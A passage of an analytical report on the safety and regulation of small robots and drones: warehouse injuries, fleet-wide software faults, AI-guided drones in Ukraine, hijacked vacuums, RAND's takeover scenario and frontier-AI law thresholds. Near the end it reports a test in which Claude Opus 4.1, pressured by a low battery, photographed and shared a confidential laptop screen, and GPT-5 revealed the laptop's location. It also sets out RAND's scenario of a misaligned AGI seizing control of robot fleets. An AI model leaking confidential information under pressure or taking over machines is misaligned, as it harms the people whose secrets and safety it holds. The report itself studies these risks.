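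The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences-in-differences. A simpler version might compare how much injuries rise in a busy week at warehouses with and without robots. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, such as robotic warehouses being larger. A third comparison removes some influences that the first two miss. The method is more convincing than comparing average injury rates, but it could still mislead if something else changed at the robotic warehouses at the same time.

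Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries, which was especially sharp around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, to a faster pace of work. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic warehouses described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported having to pick items two or three times as fast.

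Whether the total number of injuries rises depends on how common each type was before. Suppose a warehouse without robots has S severe and N non-severe injuries a year. With robots, the total changes by

0.77N − 0.40S,

so it rises unless severe injuries outnumber non-severe ones by nearly two to one. A higher total does not necessarily mean more harm, since one broken leg may be worse than several sprains.

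Other reports seem to disagree partly because they define injuries differently. Engadget reported that an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Reveal's text in the AI Incident Database counts an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions. This definition combines many of the injuries that Burtch and colleagues separated, so a rise in injuries that led to job restrictions could hide a fall in those that led to days off.

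Amazon says its robotic warehouses had lower rates of recordable injuries and lost-time injuries than its other warehouses in 2022. These figures cover a later year, and conditions may have improved. They are also simple averages, which could differ because robotic warehouses handle different goods or have newer equipment.

A robot may always stop at a safe distance and still bring workers the next shelf too soon. Managers can reduce the resulting strain by lowering targets or rotating tasks, without changing the robots' controllers.

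### One flaw in a whole fleet

Machines that run the same software can share a flaw. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one robot fails each day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If a shared fault causes all the failures, no robots fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them fail on the remaining day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a repair team that can handle one broken robot a day could not cope with 1,000 at once.

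Something similar happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the road at 8.57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). Gioino (2026) reports that over a hundred taxis stopped and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours, some on overpasses and elevated roads. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into stopped taxis.

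*Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that police suspected a system failure and that Baidu did not respond to a request for comment. The cause could have been a flaw in the cars' software or a problem with a central service they all relied on. Stopping may have been reasonable for one faulty car, but a hundred cars stopping at once blocked roads across the city.

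A US recall is clearer evidence of a flaw in shared software. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, almost its entire US fleet. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had driven into motorway construction zones in at least 13 cases. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had passed signs marking a closed ramp. The US road safety regulator said that every recalled vehicle had the flaw, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

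The flaw in Waymo's cars mattered only when a car reached a closed road, so the cars did not all fail together. There is one known case for every 300 vehicles, so most of the fleet could have driven for months without any sign of a problem. A flaw makes many machines fail at once only if they meet the trigger at the same time, as they might after a faulty update or the loss of a shared server.

Robotic lawnmowers need far less computation than robotaxis, but they can also share a flaw. If a manufacturer sent 10,000 mowers an update that made them misread their lift sensors, all of them might keep their blades spinning when someone picked them up. A single faulty rule would be enough to cause this, and the owners would have no reason to suspect it until someone got hurt.

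Shared software also has a large safety benefit, because a company that finds a flaw can correct it in every machine, including those that haven't had an accident. Replacing a badly designed blade on 10,000 mowers would take much longer than sending them new software. However, an attacker who gained control of the update system could change every machine just as quickly.

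## Deliberate harm with cheap or hijacked machines

Someone who wants to hurt people with small machines can build or buy them, or hijack other people's. Neither approach necessarily takes much computation. The evidence on built or bought machines comes mostly from the war in Ukraine, and the evidence on hijacking comes mostly from household robots.

### Guidance for the last kilometre

Soldiers steer most of Ukraine's small attack drones by radio, watching through the drones' cameras. If jamming cuts the signal, the drone usually crashes. Onboard guidance can prevent this by taking over for the end of the flight. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports that a person selects the target and the drone then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres by itself. The article summarises research by Kateryna Bondar of the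 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At 20 metres a second, the drone covers that distance in 5 to 50 seconds. If the radio link has gone, nobody can call the drone off during that time, even if a civilian walks into view.

Ukrainian developers mostly started with free, open-source models and retrained them on battlefield data. Training a small image-recognition model from scratch takes very roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, several hundred million times less than training Grok 4 took, and retraining an existing model takes even less. The finished model can run on an embedded processor roughly comparable to a phone's.

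Reported prices vary widely. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module that reportedly costs about $50. Euromaidan Press, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Pentagon is paying for 33,000 AI "strike kits" for Ukraine. The contract was reportedly worth about $50 million, or about $1,500 a kit, but a kit may contain more than a basic module.

AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024. Bondar could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for that year, though she cautioned that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the army wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

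### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The Fourth Law claims that its module makes strikes up to four times as likely to succeed. Bondar similarly reports that autonomous guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. This agreement is limited support for the company's claim, because an outside researcher has to get such numbers from soldiers and manufacturers. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison.

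Breaking Defense's account also doesn't make clear whether the two rates count the same thing. Suppose an army launches 100 guided drones and 50 get close enough to lock onto a target. If 75% of those 50 hit, the success rate is 75% per lock but only about 38% per launch. Comparing the per-lock rate with a per-launch rate for ordinary drones would exaggerate the benefit of guidance.

Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable give another reason for caution. Jamming cannot cut them off, but Army Technology reports that they still miss as much as 80% of the time. Jamming therefore can't be the only reason that drones miss, and guidance that only replaced the radio link would not explain so large an improvement. Bondar suggests that guidance may also correct for tired or poorly trained pilots. Crews may also save guided drones for easier targets. Around mid-2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI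 drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that guided drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

Breaking Defense's estimate of a twelve-fold increase in killing power looks too high even if guidance works as well as Bondar reports. If half of all drones became four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise by a factor of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. If the number of drones also rose from 2 million to 4.5 million a year, the Australian Army Research Centre's figure for 2025, the factor would still be less than six.

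People still choose most targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes full autonomy as an aspiration, and KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) found a year later that military AI still mostly operated with a human in the loop. However, the AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses Bondar's claim that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat.

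### The UN talks in late 2026

Countries have been discussing limits on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Its decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards treaty talks. The following month 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions pass by majority vote but are not binding.

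The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries, but gives a detailed account of the drafting. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". At 4.30 a.m. on 21 November, delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding. A group of experts will report back in 2028.

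Countries besides Russia also resisted binding rules. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Two EU diplomats claimed that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were opposed too, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The United States has long argued that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons.

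The International Committee of the Red Cross, guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted the outcome (ICRC, 2026). Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, and that better technology cannot fix this. If she is right, such weapons would be unacceptable even if they hit their targets more often and struck fewer wrong ones.

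A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by what they do would cover a drone with a $50 module as well as an expensive missile. But if the definition required the machine to choose its own target, it would exclude most of the guidance that Ukraine uses. Treaties also bind governments, but individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or make some autonomous weapons, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told NPR. Governments would have to restrict those weapons through domestic law, and many AI laws exempt military uses.

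### Household robots under a stranger's control

In May 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several US cities. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that they shouted racist insults through the speakers and that one used a vacuum to chase a dog. An intruder could also watch through the camera and drive the machine around the home. There appears to be no public count of the vacuums at risk. Security researchers had reported flaws in several Ecovacs products, including a lawnmower. Ecovacs at first told customers that they did not need to worry excessively, then promised a security update for the X2 in November 2024.

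In March 2025, security researchers reported that outsiders could reach Unitree's Go1 robot dogs over the internet, see through their cameras and make them move. They identified about 1,900 of the robots. Unitree shut down the service involved and noted that it no longer sold the Go1. In September, researchers disclosed a flaw in newer Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, that could give an intruder full control of a robot and let an attack spread to others nearby. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had completed most of the fixes.

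The largest of these exposures became public in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, found he could reach about 7,000 others in 24 countries. The Verge reported that he could see live video and floor plans of homes, listen through microphones and control the robots. He reported the problem instead of exploiting it. DJI said it had already found the flaw itself and fixed it with two updates that month.

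None of these cases appears to have injured anyone. The main harm was to privacy, which depends little on a robot's strength. A slow robot vacuum with a camera can spy on a family as well as a humanoid can, and people are more likely to own the vacuum.

### RAND's robot catastrophe

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could one day put millions of robots under hostile control. The attacker could be a criminal, an organised group, an enemy state or a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The harm could range from stalking one person to a coordinated attack on a major port.

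The paper does not estimate how likely any of this is. RAND also ran a "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times, with participants playing senior US officials advising on a response (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Such exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but they provide no evidence about how likely an attack is.

Much of the scenario does not depend on AGI, as the table shows.

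| Part of the scenario | What the attacker needs | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on or frightening someone at home | Ordinary intrusion | Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 |
| Reaching thousands of robots | Ordinary intrusion into something they share | DJI vacuums, 2026 |
| Blocking roads with stopped cars | One command to a whole fleet | Baidu taxis in Wuhan, 2026, with no known attacker |
| Making a vehicle crash | Intrusion and control of its steering or brakes | A Jeep in a 2015 demonstration, without a crash |
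| Coordinating many kinds of robots as people fight back | Highly capable AI or a great many skilled operators | None known |
| An AI attacking on its own initiative | Highly capable AI | None known |

The Jeep demonstration led Fiat Chrysler to recall 1.4 million vehicles in 2015. It showed that people can take control of a vehicle without help from a large language model, though capable AI could make such intrusions easier and more frequent.

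Coordinating many robots is much harder. An intruder can send the same "stop" command to 10,000 robots, but steering each one through a different house would take something like 10,000 people. The robots' own navigation software could do some of the steering, since a robot vacuum can already cross a room, but it could not decide what to do when someone shut a door or pulled out the battery. An AGI might make those decisions for every robot at once, so RAND's catastrophic cases depend on AGI, unlike its cases of stalking and assault.

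### RAND's pyramid and its preference for specialised robots

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid. The base is safe design, such as having a broken robot move somewhere harmless and wait. The middle layer is security against physical tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including liability, mandatory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They think existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. This supports the view that ordinary product safety and cybersecurity can handle most of the problem, although the household cases show that companies do not always do so.

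Some of the proposals would help even if AGI never arrived. Limiting a robot's speed and torque makes it less dangerous under anyone's control, as long as an intruder cannot remove the limit. Other proposals could create new weaknesses. The paper suggests that robots should accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, which would stop a stranger from sending one over the air. But if an attacker had broken into the manufacturer's systems, the station would deliver the malicious update too.

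The paper also suggests requiring robots to have wireless receivers that let authorised people shut them down or send them away from danger. These could end an attack quickly, but anyone who learned to imitate the signal could stop every robot in range, including an ambulance or a machine helping someone out of bed.

Vermeer and colleagues prefer specialised robots to general-purpose ones. They argue that a robot should have only the sensors, strength and processing power its job requires, and that designers should have to justify anything more. They point out that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. A G1 humanoid, at about 35 kilograms and 1.3 metres tall, would release more than 200 joules if it fell over. The humanoid could also open doors and pick up tools.

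A household might need several specialised machines to replace one humanoid, and each would be another device to keep secure. The paper acknowledges that few restrictions, if any, come without an economic cost.

Restricting onboard processing would probably achieve less than its proponents hope. They argue that a robot unable to run a large model is less useful to an attacker with AGI. This is true if the robot is offline, but a connected robot could take commands from a model in a data centre, much as the hacked Ecovacs robots took commands from human intruders. Ukraine's drones also show that a small processor is enough for a machine to finish an attack after a person has chosen the target.

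A specialised machine can also be powerful. Several of the RAND paper's examples involve driverless cars, trains and large drones, each built for one kind of job, and the paper accepts that some of these may need their own restrictions. A robot mower does only one job, but an intruder who could disable its lift sensor would control an exposed spinning blade. A mechanical switch that cut power to the blade whenever someone lifted the mower would still work, whatever software the intruder had installed.

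## Why frontier AI safety frameworks do not reach small robots

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on the most capable AI models, and the companies that build those models have their own safety policies. A racing drone or a robot mower falls outside these rules for several independent reasons. Its controller takes too little computation to train and does only one job, and the injuries it causes are usually too few to count as catastrophic. Many of the developers' safeguards also work best for a model that runs on their own servers.

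### Compute thresholds in the EU and three US states

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as the number of users.

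These duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative, so exceptions are possible. The Commission gives a model trained only to play games as an example that fails the test. A network that produces only motor commands also fails it, however much computation its training took.

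California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Its law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers of such models must publish basic facts about each new release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

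The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. It was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

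Illinois also reserves the regulation of AI to the state (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Depending on how courts interpret this, a city might be unable to regulate the software in delivery robots, even though the state's frontier law does not cover that software.

### Training a champion in 50 minutes

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the control network of Swift, the drone that beat human champions, in 50 minutes on one desktop workstation. A high-end desktop graphics processor of that period can perform about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, so training took at most

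50 × 60 × 3.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

This is about a hundred-millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a billionth of the threshold in the three states. The same processor would take about 8,800 years at full speed to reach the EU threshold.

The calculation leaves out Swift's fine-tuning with real flight data. Heim and Koessler, citing Epoch AI, put this at about 200% of the original training compute, whereas an estimate based on the number of simulated steps is 20%. Even the larger figure would raise the total only to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Both percentages are unusually high. Fine-tuning a large model typically adds about 1%, so Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count, but the state laws include it.

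| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with the states' 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump-and-turn mower | None | None | None |
| Swift's control network | At most about 10¹⁷ | A hundred-millionth | A billionth |
| *SONIC* humanoid controller | At most about 10²² | A thousandth | A ten-thousandth |
| Helix robot foundation model | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Grok 4 language model | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times | 5 times |

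Helix, the model in Figure's humanoid, was trained with slightly less than the 10²³ FLOP required by the Commission's test for general-purpose models. A larger successor might pass that test, since part of Helix is a vision-language model. But the provider of a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP normally has duties only on documentation, transparency and copyright, and does not have to assess systemic risk.

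Robot foundation models may not stay below the thresholds for long. The training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year. If that of robot models grew at the same rate from Helix's level in early 2025, the largest would pass the EU threshold in early 2028 and the American one in mid-2029. Developers have no comparable reason to enlarge small flight controllers, because a bigger network would be harder to fit on the drone and might not fly it any better.

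### Why a narrow controller would fail the definition anyway

Lowering the compute thresholds would not bring Swift under the state laws, because the laws count only foundation models as frontier models. All three define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Swift's control network learned to fly around one track and can do nothing else without retraining.

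The laws do not exclude robots as such. Their definition of an AI model includes systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which would cover a neural network that steers a drone. Robot foundation models probably also meet the definition of a foundation model, since developers train them on broad data to do many tasks. These models fall outside the laws mainly because they are trained with too little compute.

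An earlier draft of New York's law could have covered some small models. It applied to any model produced by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, according to the New York State Senate. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. A company that distilled a frontier model into one small enough for a household robot would have had duties under the draft. The draft would not have covered Eschmann and colleagues' drone controller, because the thousand networks it was trained to imitate were also tiny. The 2026 text has no distillation clause.

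### More than 50 casualties in one incident

Most of the duties in the state laws concern "catastrophic risk". All three laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The earlier New York draft set the casualty threshold at 100.

The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

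- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model that used a fleet of robots to attack a crowd could fit this definition. Most of the accidents described so far could not, even if a frontier model had caused them. The 41 deaths that Layne found in the United States over 26 years would not exceed the threshold of 50 even if they had all happened on the same day. Accidents also fit the list of crimes poorly, because murder and assault generally require intent or recklessness.

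A system can cause casualties on this scale without a large model. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS killed 189 and 157 people. A law based on training compute would not have covered MCAS, which used no training compute, although aviation regulators were already responsible for it.

The duty to report accidents covers much less serious harm. A "critical safety incident" includes the loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury. If a household robot operated by a frontier model in a data centre broke someone's wrist, the model's developer might have to report it, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York and Illinois. That would depend largely on whether a clumsy movement counts as "loss of control", a term missing from the laws' lists of definitions. California and Illinois also encourage frontier developers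 to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models, but a robot maker that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer.

The EU's rules come somewhat closer to covering robots. The AI Act's introductory recitals list "the capacity to control physical systems" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and the Act's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person. But the Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers may identify other risks, including physical ones, but only for a model that is already classed as posing systemic risk.

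The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. None of these policies has a separate category for injuries caused by robots, even though Google DeepMind develops models for robots.

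The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, also concerns general-purpose AI, though its scope does not depend on a compute threshold. It groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, with no separate category for robots. A robot run by a general-purpose model could still fail in several of the ways the report describes.

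### Safeguards that depend on a hosted model

If someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, the developer has several ways to prevent harm. It has trained the model to refuse such requests, a separate program can screen the question and the answer, and staff can review the logs and close the account. Because the model runs on the developer's servers, the user cannot simply turn these protections off.

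The safeguards in frontier AI safety frameworks do not suit Swift's drone-control network. Its input is 31 numbers describing the drone and the next gate, so it receives no requests to refuse. It runs on the drone, where no outside server checks its commands. Anyone with a copy could retrain it to fly a different course, and the developer would have no way to know.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while people are using them. For 15 of them, the underlying technology is already in commercial use. However, the ratings describe models hosted by major providers, and Ansari notes that safeguards that depend on the provider's platform are less effective when a model runs on someone's own hardware. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into the model. The 15 is therefore a poor guide to how many would work on a robot that carries its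 own computer.

Running a model on the robot also has safety benefits. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (Physical AI Safety Institute, 2026) points out that robot makers have strong reasons to run models locally, because connections can be slow or drop out. A humanoid that relied on a distant server for balance could fall if the wireless network failed. But the institute thinks local computation will make robot foundation models harder to protect from hacking and from users who want to remove their guardrails.

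Its paper also explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests may not carry over to robots. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common way to build a robot foundation model is to take a vision-language model, reassign its least-used tokens to stand for movements, and fine-tune it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. A model that has learned to answer a dangerous question with a written refusal may not have learned to withhold a dangerous sequence of movements. The institute found that some of the original model's concepts survive this fine-tuning, so the model may keep some of its safety training.

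Developers of software agents also rely on being able to undo mistakes. An agent can edit a copy of a database before it changes the real one, and an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup. A robot maker can rehearse a task in simulation, but no simulation matches the real machine exactly, and a crushed finger can't be undone. Some software mistakes are equally permanent, such as publishing a person's medical records, but a robot's mistakes often take physical effect before anyone can review them.

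Small robots still have safeguards, such as lift switches, force limits and blades that fold away, which do not depend on a server or on the controller's training. The Physical AI Safety Institute acknowledges a rich literature on the safety of robots with narrow tasks, but it is concerned about general-purpose models. It argues that companies have raised over $18.7 billion for these models while dedicated safety funding "rounds to zero". The institute is raising money for such safety research, and its estimate may leave out the ordinary engineering that companies do to make a product safe enough to sell.

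### Tests of language models on robots

Researchers have begun to test whether large models make safe decisions about physical situations. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about what a robot should do. The benchmark is based partly on hospital reports of human injuries. It also includes undesirable situations that the researchers created from real scenes using image and text generation.

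The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a written set of rules for robot behaviour. The best result was 84.3% agreement with people, using rules that a model had generated from real-world data and then amended. This was better than using no rules or rules that people had written. The model still disagreed with people about one time in six, but the benchmark concentrates on situations that someone might find undesirable, so a household robot would not make mistakes that often in ordinary use. Agreement on a question also does not show that a robot would carry out the right action smoothly and in time.

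Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical settings, gave language models control of a real robot vacuum with a camera and asked them to help deliver butter in an office (Sharrock et al., *Butter-Bench*, 2025). The subtasks included finding the right package and noticing that the person who had ordered the butter had moved. The best model scored 40% on average, compared with 95% for people. Both tests used models from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

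A low score on *Butter-Bench* mostly means that a model was not very useful, not that it was dangerous. Andon Labs tested safety more directly in another experiment. It put models under pressure by letting the robot's battery run low, then offered a charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 took the picture and shared it. The Physical AI Safety Institute interprets this as evidence that the model's restrictions are shallow, since the same model refuses to reveal secrets in text. Andon Labs suggested instead that the picture was so blurry that the model probably did not realise it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was.

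One such case cannot settle how well guardrails transfer to robots, but it does suggest that developers should test them there instead of assuming that a chatbot's good behaviour will carry over. Frontier frameworks could require this testing, because the models in these tests are large and mostly hosted. The results are much less relevant to a drone controller of a few thousand parameters, which holds no confidential information and has no knowledge of everyday objects.

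### Whether lower thresholds would help

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) argues that rules based on compute leave serious gaps because small models are becoming more capable. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected test scores for more than 5,000 open-source language models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these benchmarks, so the fall in the size needed for real work could be smaller.

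Puri then estimated how much computation an attacker would need for digital campaigns, including disinformation, targeted phishing emails, cloned voices and fake images. The estimates scale up measurements of individual tasks, such as generating one image, to match real cases, and assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could meet even the highest estimates. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out all the campaigns.

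Governments could respond by restricting smaller amounts of computation, but Puri found that this would also affect many ordinary users. Five legitimate tasks each needed more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. They included predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls and recognising objects for self-driving vehicles.

Nearly all of Puri's evidence concerns digital harm, and it measures the computation needed to carry out tasks, whereas the frontier laws count the computation used to train a model. Even so, the argument against lower thresholds is even stronger for robots. A threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP would be low enough to include Swift's control network. At the speed that Heim and Koessler give for an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, one chip could pass that threshold in about five minutes. The threshold would therefore cover many student projects,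 but it would not cover the mower, because its hand-written rules required no training.

Puri gives drone swarms as an example of a threat that becomes more severe with scale and that limits on computation would help contain. It is doubtful that such limits would help with small drones. A controller is trained once, and copying it to 10,000 drones adds nothing to its training compute. Each drone then needs only a cheap processor, as Ukraine's guidance modules show. Restricting motors, batteries or explosives would probably limit a swarm more effectively than restricting computation.

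Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that more compute tends to lower a model's error during training, lower error tends to improve its capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to increase risk. Each link is imperfect, so the connection between compute and risk is weaker than any one of them. They still defend compute thresholds as a first filter for general-purpose models, because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and a high threshold spares small companies. Regulators can then use closer tests to decide what precautions a particular model needs.

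They also consider whether a specialised field should have its own threshold, as biology did under a since-revoked US executive order. They would ask whether more compute reliably makes models in that field more capable and risky, and whether the threshold would affect a manageable number of developers. Small robot controllers meet neither condition well. SuperMimic got a better tracking score than SONIC with far less computation, and anyone with a good laptop can train a drone to fly.

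Robot foundation models are better candidates for their own compute threshold. Few companies can afford to train the largest ones, and more general models could plausibly bring new risks. But the evidence that their abilities grow predictably with compute is much weaker than for language models, so a regulator would have little basis for deciding where to set the threshold.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

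Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety efforts should not focus mainly on the model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on context the model does not have. For example, a marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email. They conclude that the main defences should lie outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent email when it arrives.

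The argument applies even more clearly to robots. Eschmann and colleagues flew one network on drones of very different weights. Testing the network alone could not show how hard a particular drone would hit someone, or whether it was flying over an empty field or a school playground.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that risk comes from a model combined with particular data and a particular use. It shows that small models can outperform large ones on narrow tasks. In one test, models had to mark the part of an image that matched a written description. The score was the average overlap between the marked area and the correct one, where 100 is a perfect match. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

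Gupta and colleagues note that the same kind of technology can assess damage to buildings or identify military targets. A regulator who looked only at size would pay more attention to PaliGemma, although UniLSeg would be the better choice for either task. This comparison comes from a single benchmark, and PaliGemma can do many things that UniLSeg cannot, so size may still matter to risk in general.

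The model also affects safety. MonoRace's early control network overheated the motors because of how its developers had trained it, and better training fixed the problem. A model that can plan an attack or deceive its users may also be dangerous in many settings, so it makes sense to examine it before anyone decides how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore most convincing for machines whose danger comes mainly from their mass, speed and surroundings, and less convincing for a general-purpose model that could be used almost anywhere.

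### An omission or a division of labour

California's legislators deliberately left small models out of SB 53. They wrote in its findings that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. A State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, its vetoed predecessor, and as aimed at the "most powerful and expensive models". From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but these changes are meant to keep the definitions focused on the frontier.

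None of these passages mentions robots. They show that legislators chose to exclude small foundation models, but not that anyone considered drone controllers and decided that other laws were enough. New York's law states that its duties add to those under other laws, so those laws still apply. Heim and Koessler expect most AI rules not to depend on compute, and suggest that other regulation partly covers the risks from low-compute models.

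This division of labour makes sense for small, narrow controllers. Requiring the maker of a robot mower to assess whether the mower could help to build a biological weapon would waste time. A compute threshold would not make the mower's blade safer, and an engineer can test the blade, lift switch and stopping distance directly.

Other industries already regulate serious physical risks without measuring computation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation guidance that failures that prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is unacceptable. These limits apply to the outcome, whether the cause is a faulty valve or a faulty neural network.

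A similar limit for household robots would have to account for the number of robots in use. Ten million robots each working 500 hours a year would accumulate five billion hours, so one fatal failure per billion hours would mean about five deaths a year. Regulators would also need reliable records of injuries and hours of use, which are missing even from the factory data. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for frontier AI too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. Estimates for a mower should be easier to make, because engineers can repeat a test hundreds of times.

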